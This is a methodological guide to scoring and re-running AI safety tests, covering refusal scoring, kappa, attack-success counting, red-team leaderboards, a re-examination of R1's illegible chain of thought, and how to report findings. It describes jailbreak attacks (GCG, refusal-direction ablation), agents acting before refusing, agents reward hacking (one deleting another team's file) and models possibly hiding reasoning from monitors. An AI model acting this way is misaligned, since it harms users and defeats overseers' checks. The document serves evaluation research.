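| Replies | What they contain | Has a refusal phrase | Names no combination | Declines outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | A warning that you should never mix cleaners, with no examples | Yes | Yes | No |
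| 3 | "I can't recommend mixing cleaners", then a list of what to keep apart | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | A plain list of what to keep apart | No | No | No |
| Total refusals | | 9 | 6 | 2 |

A and B first reported totals of nine and two, so a difference in scoring alone could produce a disagreement as wide as theirs. Someone who asks this question needs to know the combinations, so "names no combination" is the best rule for a claim about safety advice. "Declines outright" suits a claim about whether the model will discuss the subject at all.

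### Four ways to score a reply

A phrase search is free, takes seconds and gives the same result every time. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reprints a common list of 37 phrases that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". A program using this list would count "You should never mix bleach with ammonia" as a refusal. It would also count replies that neither refuse nor help as compliance, an error that Abbas and colleagues found.

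Phrase searches work even less well for agents, which can run a command before they write a refusal. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on a new agent test by the leaderboard company Arena, says that in 29.5% of cases the model took an action before refusing. Some of those actions may have been harmless, but a scorer has to read the commands to find out.

A judge model scores replies using written instructions, often called a rubric. At $1 per million tokens, scoring 1,000 replies costs about a dollar if each reply and its instructions total 1,000 tokens. The scores depend heavily on the instructions. One prompt that Wan and colleagues took from an earlier paper shows the judge only the reply and has it rate harm from 1 to 5, so the rating can't reflect whether the model did what the user asked. A judge can also score identical replies differently, as Larsen's did in some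 cases.

Human raters take far longer. At a minute per reply, one person needs about 17 hours to score 1,000 replies. People are better at recognising a joke, but they can't check claims about subjects they don't know. Wan and colleagues note that a rater with programming experience can tell whether code would work, yet may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Seeing the reply can also change how a rater reads the request. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains that graders at Scale, a company that sells red-teaming, rate each request before they see the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious.

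Several judges can also vote. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) uses three models to compare each answer with a source text, and the majority decides whether the answer is faithful to it. This costs three times as much as one judge. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if all three misunderstand the same kind of reply, voting doesn't help. The paper doesn't compare the panel with a single well-instructed judge, so it doesn't establish how much the extra judges improve the scoring.

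### Measuring agreement with kappa

Wan and colleagues applied eight scorers to the same 2,080 replies to see how much the choice of scorer matters. The replies came from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which each received 520 harmful requests under each of two attacks. In one attack, GCG, a program finds a string of characters by trial and error and adds it to the request. The other, refusal-direction ablation, alters the model's internal calculations to suppress refusals, much as abliteration does.

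Wan also labelled the 1,040 GCG replies by hand, using a rule fixed in advance. For serious requests, such as weapons or hacking, a reply counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they wouldn't work. For requests for fake news or insults, a reply counted only if the text could cause harm. A reply that agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a sauce recipe counted as a failure.

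The phrase search compares with Wan's labels like this:

| | Wan: success | Wan: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search: success | 41 | 27 | 68 |
| Phrase search: failure | 7 | 965 | 972 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

The two agree on 1,006 of the 1,040 replies, or 96.7%. That sounds excellent, but a program that labelled every attack a failure would agree with Wan on 992 replies, or 95.4%, without finding a single success. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance:

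κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Wan labelled 48 replies as successes and the phrase search labelled 68. If they had handed out those labels at random, their expected agreement would be:

chance agreement = (48 ÷ 1,040 × 68 ÷ 1,040) + (992 ÷ 1,040 × 972 ÷ 1,040) = 0.894

Kappa is therefore (0.967 − 0.894) ÷ (1 − 0.894), or 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and the program that always outputs "failure" would score 0.

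Kappa also depends on how often attacks succeed. If half the attacks had succeeded and the phrase search had made mistakes at the same rates, its kappa would have been 0.83. A judge model's published kappa may therefore not apply to a tester's own set of replies.

For three or more scorers, Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula, with observed agreement measured over every pair of votes. Suppose three scorers label 100 replies. They all agree on 80 and split two to one on the other 20, so one of the three pairs of votes matches on each of those 20. Observed agreement is 0.80 + 0.20 ÷ 3, or 0.867. If 30% of all votes are for "refusal", chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7², or 0.58, and kappa is 0.68. Volunteers can calculate kappa by having three people label the same 100 replies separately. A high value would mean that they apply the rule in the same way, but the rule itself could still be bad.

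### The same replies under eight scorers

The table below compares six of the eight scorers with Wan's labels on the GCG replies. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier are models trained to label text. The last two rows show GPT-4o with different instructions.

| Scorer | Successes counted | Missed | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 48 | | | |
| Phrase search | 68 | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
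| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's Moderation service | 58 | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 48 | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale counted 48 successes, as many as Wan, because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancelled out. Its success rate was right, but a tester who picked one of those 48 replies at random to post as an example would have had a one in three chance of posting a failure.

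The success rate calculated from that scorer's ratings also depended on the cutoff. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave 4.6%, while counting only the top rating, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%.

Scorers can even disagree about which model is easier to break. By Wan's labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of those to Llama-3, a difference that could easily be chance. The HarmBench classifier gave a higher rate for Llama-2 (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama-3), while OpenAI's service gave a higher rate for Llama-3 (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama-2). Of these last two differences, only the one from OpenAI's service was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

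Both gaps come largely from errors that affect one model more than the other. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successes but only 5 of Llama-2's 22, and most of the missed Llama-3 replies were to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's service flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that Wan didn't count. Most were refusals, apparently flagged because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Using the same scorer for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

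Wan's labels aren't definitive either, because they come from one person and another rater might judge some replies differently. All the judge prompts ran on one model, GPT-4o, and the version of Llama Guard's prompt left out its usual list of hazards. But the scorers disagree with each other regardless of whose labels are right.

A tester can correct a count by checking part of it by hand. Suppose a phrase search finds refusals in 400 of 1,000 replies. The tester reads 50 of those at random and finds that 30 really are refusals, then reads 50 of the other 600 and finds one refusal that the search missed:

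corrected refusals = 400 × 30 ÷ 50 + 600 × 1 ÷ 50 = 252

The refusal rate falls from 40% to about 25%, give or take 6 points because few replies were checked. Reading 100 replies takes an hour or two and matters most when the behaviour is rare. The phrase search wrongly counted 2.7% of the failed attacks in Wan's set as successes, so it could give a success rate near 3% even when every attack had failed.

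### Counting attempts

Even with perfect scoring, a tester has to decide what to divide by. The formula for rare behaviour also gives the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, if each succeeds with probability p:

chance of any success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | If 1% succeed | If 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

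One tester can report a 5% success rate and another 64% for the same model and prompts if the first scores each attempt separately and the second counts a request as a success when any of 20 attempts succeeds.

In practice, repeated attempts at one request aren't independent, so the formula usually overstates the increase. Arena's test shows by how much. Arena took 735 dangerous requests, mostly about hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other models scored the results. 凤凰网 reports that, on average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs and carried out 28.8% of requests at least once in five runs.

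The least cautious model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, 95% of requests would have succeeded at least once in five attempts, but only 68.3% did. The model refused nearly a third of the requests all five times and complied with the others in about 65% of runs. A tester can't convert between the share of runs that succeed and the share of requests that succeed at least once without the results for each request.

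The way compliance is counted can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model X always carries out 10% of harmful requests and never carries out the rest, while model Y has a 5% chance of carrying out any harmful request on each attempt. Measured per attempt, X complies twice as often as Y. But if each request is tried 20 times, X carries out 10% of the requests at least once, and Y carries out about 64%.

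The unit being counted can also be unclear. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports one violation every 25 chats for a Gray Swan contest with 60,000 violations. Gray Swan's published totals for the contest work out to one success every 29 attempts. A "chat" and an "attempt" may not be the same thing.

One way around the problem is to measure what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This measure doesn't depend on an arbitrary number of attempts, but it does depend on the attackers' skill.

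### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works better. Some comparisons are between different quantities, and others use numbers that poorly measure what they are supposed to represent.

Wan and colleagues' results support the complaint about poor measures. Among the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest used a definition from earlier work or from the model that scored the replies. A reader who sees a 4% success rate in one of these papers and 8% in another can't tell whether the second model is easier to attack or its scorer counts more replies as harmful.

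Two tests of open-weight models show how comparing different quantities can mislead. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including cyberattacks. Scale's highest figure for cyber misuse was 44%, for an open-weight model it doesn't name. Both figures could describe the same model, so they don't show that the one Scale tested is safer. FAR.AI's testers had a public jailbreak that already worked on an earlier DeepSeek model, whereas Scale spread its prompts over 20 tactics. If one tactic worked every time and each of the others worked 41% of the time, the average would be 44%.

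However, refusal-direction ablation was far more successful than GCG under all eight of Wan and colleagues' scorers, by between 58 and 91 percentage points, so we can tell which attack worked better on those two models without settling what counts as harm. A comparison is safe when the gap is much larger than any difference in scoring or counting could produce. Hardly any gap between studies that count attempts differently is large enough, since counting alone can turn a 5% success rate into 64%.

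### Three results near 44%

In the nine days from November 24 to December 3, 2026, three organisations published results of about 44% for an open-weight model:

| Who ran the test | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 44% of prompts | Replies that would help an attacker and are specific enough to act on |
| Gray Swan | 44.1% of runs | Cheating by an agent on an ordinary task |
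| Arena | 44.2% of runs | Carrying out a dangerous request as an agent |

Someone skimming the headlines might think that three teams had independently confirmed one finding, but the resemblance is a coincidence.

Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models in September. A judge model marked a reply as a violation if it was "offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on", so a vague reply would pass even if it didn't refuse. Every closed frontier model had a violation rate under 16%, and the two best were under 1%. All six models were given the same prompts and scored by the same rule, so a gap of at least 28 points is unlikely to be a scoring error, though filters at the closed services may explain part of it.

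It's less clear how well the 44% represents open-weight models in general. Oathout and colleagues call the model "leading" in their summary and "highest-scoring" in the main text, where a high score means more violations. So it may be the least cautious model they tested, not the most capable open one. Arena's rates for 15 open-weight models range from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2%, so no single model should be assumed to be typical.

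Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the "independent tracker" in the news on December 2, covers 17 benchmarks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst as agents. But the two worst models for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, were closed: Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The four open-weight models had rates of 16.6% to 44.1%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Nobody requested this careless behaviour, so the reward-hacking rates don't measure willingness to help an attacker.

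The tracker's own benchmarks also rank models differently. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in material an agent reads, although Gemini did badly on cheating. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did poorly on hidden instructions. Its figure of 94.3% is probably the rate of at least one success in 15 attempts. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, people broke the same model in 11.4% of attempts. If attempts were independent, that rate would give an 84% chance of at least one success in 15, so the difference in counting could account for most of the gap between the two figures.

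The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. The final score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The choice of weight can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model X refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while Y refuses 80% and answers 95%. If refusals make up half the score, Y leads 87.5 to 77.5. If they make up three quarters, X leads by about 86 to 84.

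The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias and privacy, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. Scale often has to judge requests that security staff have good reason to make. A model could therefore do well on the index and badly on Scale's test without the two results contradicting each other.

None of the organisations is completely independent of AI developers. Scale sells them red-teaming, and Gray Swan sells them private evaluations but pays for its public tests itself. Scale, Gray Swan, Nvidia and Microsoft all supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with its index. Developers' money is a reason to want to see the prompts and replies, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Gray Swan, however, keeps its benchmark questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

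The overall rankings can't be compared directly because a high place means something different in each. The closest measures are the index's refusal rate on harmful requests, without its score for harmless ones, and Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse, which measure the chance of a break within one attempt. Even these two percentages wouldn't be comparable, but the order of the models might be. If one open-weight model does clearly worse than another on both, the difference is unlikely to come from one company's choice of prompts or judge.

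## Re-running a disputed finding

Testers who have saved the model's replies can settle a disagreement about scoring by scoring them again. If they disagree about what the model does, someone has to collect new replies while changing as little as possible from the first test. The July 2026 forum post on routing mentioned a published result about R1's reasoning that bad endpoints had undermined. Both sides published their data, and the researcher who had reported the result changed his mind.

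### Does R1 reason in gibberish?

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers hope to spot bad intentions by reading it, which works only if it is readable. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), a NeurIPS paper, Arun Jose reported that three open-weight models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often filled their reasoning with nonsense phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave coherent answers. Cutting the reasoning off once it became hard to read lowered accuracy by 53%. This suggested that the models got some use out of text that people can't follow.

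The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot through OpenRouter and usually found its reasoning easy to read, but the paper's examples included "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". nostalgebraist thought this looked like the output of a badly configured server, because some providers' copies of R1 produced similar "token soup" in their final answers too. The writer predicted that the problem would vary between providers and be largely absent from DeepSeek's own service.

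Jose remembered the opposite, that the providers with readable reasoning had been marked as serving quantized copies, so the gibberish seemed to come from providers serving more faithful copies. Neither could settle this from memory.

### The same code with another provider

Jose had published his code, settings and saved outputs, which nostalgebraist used for *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (April 2026). Jose's original run took the first 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, without their multiple-choice options. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was.

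The settings listed two providers, Targon and Nebius, but the saved records showed that every request had gone to Targon. The settings also specified Targon's 8-bit endpoint, which contradicted Jose's recollection. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Novita used 8 bits too. DeepSeek had released R1 at that precision, so an 8-bit label wasn't a sign of damage.

Neither Targon nor Nebius still offered R1. nostalgebraist first removed the provider setting, and OpenRouter split the requests between Novita and Azure. Azure's replies often had an empty final answer, apparently because the model had reached its length limit while still reasoning. This had happened only occasionally at Targon. nostalgebraist therefore reran the whole experiment on Novita alone.

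| | Targon, October 2025 | Novita, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scores of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Scores of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With about 300 replies on each side, the gap in illegibility is far too large to be chance. Novita's highest score was 5, given to three replies. For one of them, GPT-4o cited chemical notation that might confuse readers who don't know it, so some of the remaining illegibility may only reflect the subject matter.

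Dropping a provider after seeing its replies can bias a result. Azure was dropped here because it returned empty replies. Keeping only its complete replies would have been worse, because a model that runs out of room has usually been reasoning for a long time, so the remaining replies would have come disproportionately from easier questions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports a similar problem, in which eight of its open-weight runs returned no review. It also reports that those eight were repeated with the same pinned providers, which readers need to know because those runs got a second chance that the others didn't.

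Besides using a different provider, the re-run took place six months later, and GPT-4o scored the two sets at different times. Nobody can repeat the Targon run, but anyone can have one judge score Jose's saved reasoning and nostalgebraist's on the same day. That would rule out a change in the judge as an explanation for the difference, though the Targon text is so garbled that new scores are unlikely to make it usable as evidence.

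### Why the accuracy comparison mattered

The illegibility scores show that the two deployments differed, but not which one was faulty. Jose could have argued that Novita had altered R1 in a way that hid its natural reasoning. Both providers labelled their deployments 8-bit, but that didn't settle the question, because two 8-bit deployments can behave differently. Pape and colleagues found that the differences between serving programs remain substantial at temperature 0.7. Their largest model had 30 billion parameters and R1 has 671 billion, so their figures may not apply to R1.

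A serving fault is much more likely to lower a model's accuracy on hard science questions than to raise it. Novita's copy answered slightly more questions correctly than Targon's, so nostalgebraist concluded that if either deployment was defective, it was probably Targon's, unless Novita was secretly running a better model.

The rise in correct answers is weak evidence by itself, because samples of this size could easily differ by 3.9 percentage points by chance. The fall in incorrect answers is more convincing, at 11.5 points with a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. nostalgebraist also looked at the questions on which Targon's reasoning had been least readable, with an average score of at least 7. Targon's answers to these were wrong 78% of the time, and Novita's 48%.

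That last comparison probably exaggerates the difference. It uses questions on which Targon had just done badly, and some of that was bad luck that a second Targon run wouldn't have repeated. Choosing the questions by their difficulty for a third model would have avoided the problem. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that Novita's copy was worse.

### What Jose conceded, and what is still open

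Jose called the re-run "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad deployments had contaminated his results and left some of the paper's claims without good evidence. He said he should have tested each provider's copy on questions with known answers instead of trusting OpenRouter's labels. He had also heard from others that the judge gave high illegibility scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

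He conceded only part of the paper. He thought the results for QwQ might depend less on the provider, but wasn't confident. He also still found it interesting that the models seemed to make some use of illegible reasoning, which might help a model reach an answer even if clear reasoning would help more. This matters for safety because a model that can use text its monitors can't read may be able to hide something in it. nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run hadn't tested whether the illegible reasoning was better than none, but suspected it wasn't.

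Jose collected 100 replies to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between accuracy and legibility, although accuracy rose with legibility on many questions and fell on many others. The 53% drop is also inconclusive, because cutting off the reasoning makes it shorter, and a model may do worse simply because it has less reasoning to use. A fair control would cut off readable reasoning at the same length.

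*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, posted on April 23, describes another reader's trouble reproducing the R1 result and the limits of using a model to judge legibility. In a comment to Jose, the reader reported that different judges gave inconsistent scores and might be penalising Chinese words that made sense in context. The reader had also prefilled QwQ's reasoning to test whether illegible passages helped. These passages were initially associated with more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for the length of the reasoning. This attempt adds to the doubts about the original finding, but it can't show that Targon was the cause.

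The right definition of "illegible" may also depend on the purpose. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) is about reasoning that other models have to read, for example to monitor it or learn from it. A passage that switches into Chinese might be clear to another model but useless to a person who reads only English.

DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nostalgebraist had no official deployment to compare with. Nobody knows what went wrong at Targon. Too high a temperature could produce text like this, but there is no evidence that Targon set it too high. It's also possible that R1 occasionally writes gibberish even when served correctly. With no scores of 7 or more in about 300 replies, the rule of three puts the rate of such scores below about 1% for similar questions on Novita. The weights are still public,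 so someone with enough GPUs could build a reference deployment and test whether R1 itself writes gibberish, but this wouldn't show what Targon was running in October 2025.

### How to re-run someone's test

1. Get the code, settings, transcripts and provider log, and recalculate the published figures before sending any requests. nostalgebraist matched the paper's mean of 4.30 but not its percentages. The paper gives 29.4% for the highest illegibility scores, and the saved data give 20.3%. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion here, but in a closer dispute it might.
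2. Repeat the original condition. If the old result doesn't come back, the endpoint may have changed, or the first result may have been chance. Find that out before changing anything else. If the original provider has gone, as Targon had, say that this step was impossible and use the saved transcripts as the original side of the comparison.
3. Change one factor. Both sides should write down what they expect first, so that neither can explain away the result afterwards. nostalgebraist's prediction about providers was public before the re-run.
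4. Give every endpoint a capability check, using questions with known answers. Include the disputed prompts and the check in the same session, in case the endpoint changes between them.
5. Publish both sets of replies and scores, with the runs you dropped and the reason. Higton and colleagues recommend reporting raw responses and the fullest available metadata. nostalgebraist released the full Novita transcripts and GPT-4o's judgements, so anyone who distrusts the scores can read the reasoning.

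These steps work well when testers have one obvious cause to check. If they suspect the provider, the date and the judge, they would need a separate re-run for each, and could still miss a problem that appears only in one combination, such as one provider on one day.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, testers run every combination of the factors they suspect. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

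Four testers disagree about how often a model refuses household safety questions. They choose 100 questions together and take 25 each. Each tester sends each of their questions three times to provider X, provider Y and a reference deployment, starting a new conversation every time. They pin both providers, mix the requests to the three endpoints in random order, and repeat everything a week later. Two judge models then score every reply with the same instructions. This gives 1,800 replies, in six sets of 300, and 3,600 verdicts.

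Each tester should use all three endpoints. If one tester used only X and another used only Y, nobody could tell whether a difference in their results came from the provider or from how each person ran the test.

Re-running the test on a second date can reveal a silent change that repeated runs on one day can't. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a test of 14 deployments on two days. In 13 of them, labels differed no more between days than within a day. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model. It gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels changed overnight under the same model name. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which the researchers ran on their own GPU as a control, gave identical outputs on both days.

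These are the invented refusal rates:

| Endpoint | Date | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | First | 25% | 17% |
| Reference | Second | 27% | 19% |
| Provider Y | First | 30% | 22% |
| Provider Y | Second | 25% | 19% |
| Provider X | First | 50% | 40% |
| Provider X | Second | 47% | 39% |

Suppose tester A had used only provider X and judge 1 on the first date, while tester B had used only provider Y and judge 2 on the second date. A would have reported a refusal rate of 50% and B would have reported 19%, a gap of 31 points. The full table shows where the gap came from.

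Averaged over the other factors, the refusal rate is 44% with provider X and 24% with provider Y, so the provider accounts for 20 points of the difference. The rate averages 34% with judge 1 and 26% with judge 2, so the judge accounts for another 8. The two dates average 30.7% and 29.3%, a difference of about 1 point. The remaining 2 points or so are specific to these combinations of provider, judge and date, and could be chance.

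### Splitting the variance

The same averages can divide up the variation in the whole table. The overall refusal rate is 30%, and the variance of the 12 rates around it is 117 squared percentage points. Each factor's part is:

part = average of (average at each level − overall average)²

For the endpoints, whose averages are 22%, 24% and 44%:

endpoint part = [(22 − 30)² + (24 − 30)² + (44 − 30)²] ÷ 3 = 98.7

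The same calculation gives 16.0 for the judges and 0.4 for the dates. That leaves 1.9 for effects that depend on a combination of factors, such as one endpoint changing between dates.

Some of each part is chance, because a repeat of any set would give a slightly different rate. The testers can estimate how different from ρ, the intraclass correlation for replies to the same question. If it is 0.5:

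chance variance of one set = (1 − ρ) × p × (1 − p) ÷ n = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 300 = 0.00035

That variance is 3.5 squared percentage points, so a set's rate would typically move by about 1.9 points if the testers ran the set again. The choice of questions doesn't add to this variance because every endpoint gets the same ones.

Six sets with no real differences between them would still show a variance of about 2.9 (five sixths of 3.5) by chance. This variance is spread evenly over five independent comparisons, at about 0.58 each (3.5 ÷ 6). Two compare the three endpoints, one compares the two dates, and two measure how the differences between endpoints changed from one date to the other. The judges' part of the variance contains almost none of this chance variance, because both judges scored the same replies.

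| Source | Part | Chance within it | After removing chance | Share of 117 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 98.7 | 1.2 | 97.5 | 83% |
| Judge | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 | 14% |
| Date | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Combinations | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Chance | | | 2.9 | 2% |

The estimated variance between dates is slightly below zero. A real variance can't be negative, so analysts usually report it as zero, which means only that results differed between dates no more than chance would explain.

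The testers can't tell from the 83% which provider is at fault, so they compare both providers with the reference deployment. With both dates combined, the margin of error on the difference between two endpoints is about 3.7 points. Provider Y is 2 points above the reference, which could be chance, but provider X is 22 points above it. Without the reference, the testers would know only that X and Y disagreed, and would have to rely on a capability check, as nostalgebraist did.

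The difference between the judges has less effect on the dispute. Judge 1 counts 6 to 10 points more refusals in every set, so both judges' results show X refusing far more than Y. The refusal rates still depend on the judge, so anyone who wants to quote one should have people check a sample of the replies.

A large combinations part would change the conclusion. Suppose X had refused 60% of the time on the first date and 28% on the second, averaged over the judges. Its overall average would still be 44%, so the endpoint part wouldn't change, but the date part would rise to 32 and the combinations part to about 55. Someone who looked only at the date part might report that the model had become less cautious, although refusal rates for the reference and Y had hardly changed. The correct conclusion would be that provider X's endpoint changed between the two dates.

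The shares also describe only the endpoints, dates and judges in the test. Two judges or three endpoints are too few to estimate how much judges or endpoints vary in general. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a simulated example with three judge models, in which the estimated variation in the models' average scores was 0.077, but the 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 4.1. The testers in the invented example therefore can't claim that 83% of disagreements about open-weight models come from providers.

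### More replies or more judges?

If the testers want a more precise rate for one endpoint, they can collect more replies or use more judges. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive a formula for the variance of a benchmark score that shows the difference. Leaving out the choice of questions and the judges' own inconsistency, it becomes, for the invented numbers:

variance of one rate = 1,050 ÷ n + (16 ÷ K) × (T − K) ÷ (T − 1)

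Here n is the number of replies, K the number of judges used and T the number on the panel (2). With 300 replies and one judge picked at random, the variance is 3.5 + 16, or 19.5. Collecting 3,000 replies instead lowers it only to 16.4, because the judge's bias affects every reply. Using both judges on the original 300 replies lowers it to 3.5.

Zhu and colleagues saw this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part chat questions, with five models that also served as the judges. They repeatedly drew samples with five judgements per question. When one judge gave all five, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of samples. When the judges took turns, with the same total number of judgements, the figure fell to 20%. One reason is that some judges score their own answers higher than the other judges do. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place by its own scoring but came last by consensus.

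Safety scoring has the same problem. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score 141 replies from the safety benchmark AILuminate. About 94% were clearly safe, and most of the disagreement concerned the rest. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements over particular replies for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three versions of the judging instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, but would require nine times as many judgments as using one judge and one version. Increasing to five versions and eight repeats would require 120 times as many and reduce the error by only another 5%.

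Messing recommends a small crossed pilot before a full run to find the largest source of variation. The four testers could start with 20 of their questions, which takes 360 replies. If the judges differ by 8 points in the pilot and the results don't differ between dates, adding a third judge would be more useful than adding a third date.

Kishore also gave all three models the same bias towards longer texts in the simulated scores, and every measure of reliability and agreement still looked good. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the models' scores with human ones and checked whether the difference grew with length. The testers could run the same check on a sample of replies, looking in particular at whether both judges count a long warning as an answer when it never names a dangerous combination.

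## Reporting findings so that officials can use them

The four testers found that provider X's endpoint refuses household safety questions about twice as often as the reference deployment. Suppose they now want a consumer protection agency to look into it. The official who opens their email hasn't followed the forum thread, can't run a model and may have only ten minutes to read it.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who produce or use AI test results. All the interviewees on the policy side wanted to know who had reported a result, and all said policymakers need clear conclusions because they have little time for technical detail. Nearly all the technical evaluators cared whether they could re-run the test. A report can serve both groups if it opens with a few plain sentences and puts the details below them.

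### A filled-in report

The testers' summary could read like this, with the refusal rates averaged over the two judge models and everything invented:

> In late November 2026, provider X's copy of model M refused 44% of our household safety questions. The same model refused 22% of them when we ran it on a rented machine. X's customers may be missing safety information that the model would otherwise give them. We don't know why X's copy differs, and we tested no other model.

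The details follow:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | X's endpoint for model M refuses household safety questions more often than the developer's weights do with no system prompt or filter |
| What we ran | X's and Y's endpoints, each pinned with fallbacks off, and the developer's 8-bit release on eight rented GPUs (file hashes and software version attached) |
| Dates | November 21 and 28, 2026 |
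| Settings | Temperature 0.7, top_p 0.95, limit of 2,000 tokens, no tools, no system prompt of ours, the developer's chat template |
| Prompts | 100 questions that we chose before testing (attached), three times each per endpoint and date, always in a new conversation |
| Raw replies | All 1,800, with the provider's name and the reason each reply stopped (attached) |
| Scoring | A refusal is any reply that leaves out the safety information requested. Two judge models scored every reply (instructions attached). One of us scored 100 replies without seeing their verdicts, and agreed with judge 1 on 88 and judge 2 on 93 |
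| Denominator | 600 replies per endpoint. Judge 1 counted 291 refusals from X and 156 from the reference. Judge 2 counted 237 and 108 |
| Uncertainty | The gap is 22 points, give or take about 4 |
| Runs we repeated | Seven empty replies from X, repeated once on the same endpoint (originals attached) |
| Comparisons | Y refused 24%. We tested no other model |
| Capability check | X answered 41 of 50 science questions correctly, and the reference answered 42 |
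| Our interests | One of us works for a competitor of X. We paid for every request ourselves |
| Reply from X | We wrote to X on December 1 and have had no answer |

An official can't tell from the test whether X swapped the model or added a filter, so the claim includes neither accusation. The comparisons line is included so that readers don't take the report as evidence that model M is more cautious than competing models.

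Testers can attach all the replies to their report when the questions are about bleach. If they obtain working malware or instructions for a weapon, they should send those replies privately to whoever needs them. They can still publish the counts and a hash of the file containing the replies, so that anyone who later receives the file can confirm it is unchanged.

### What most published results leave out

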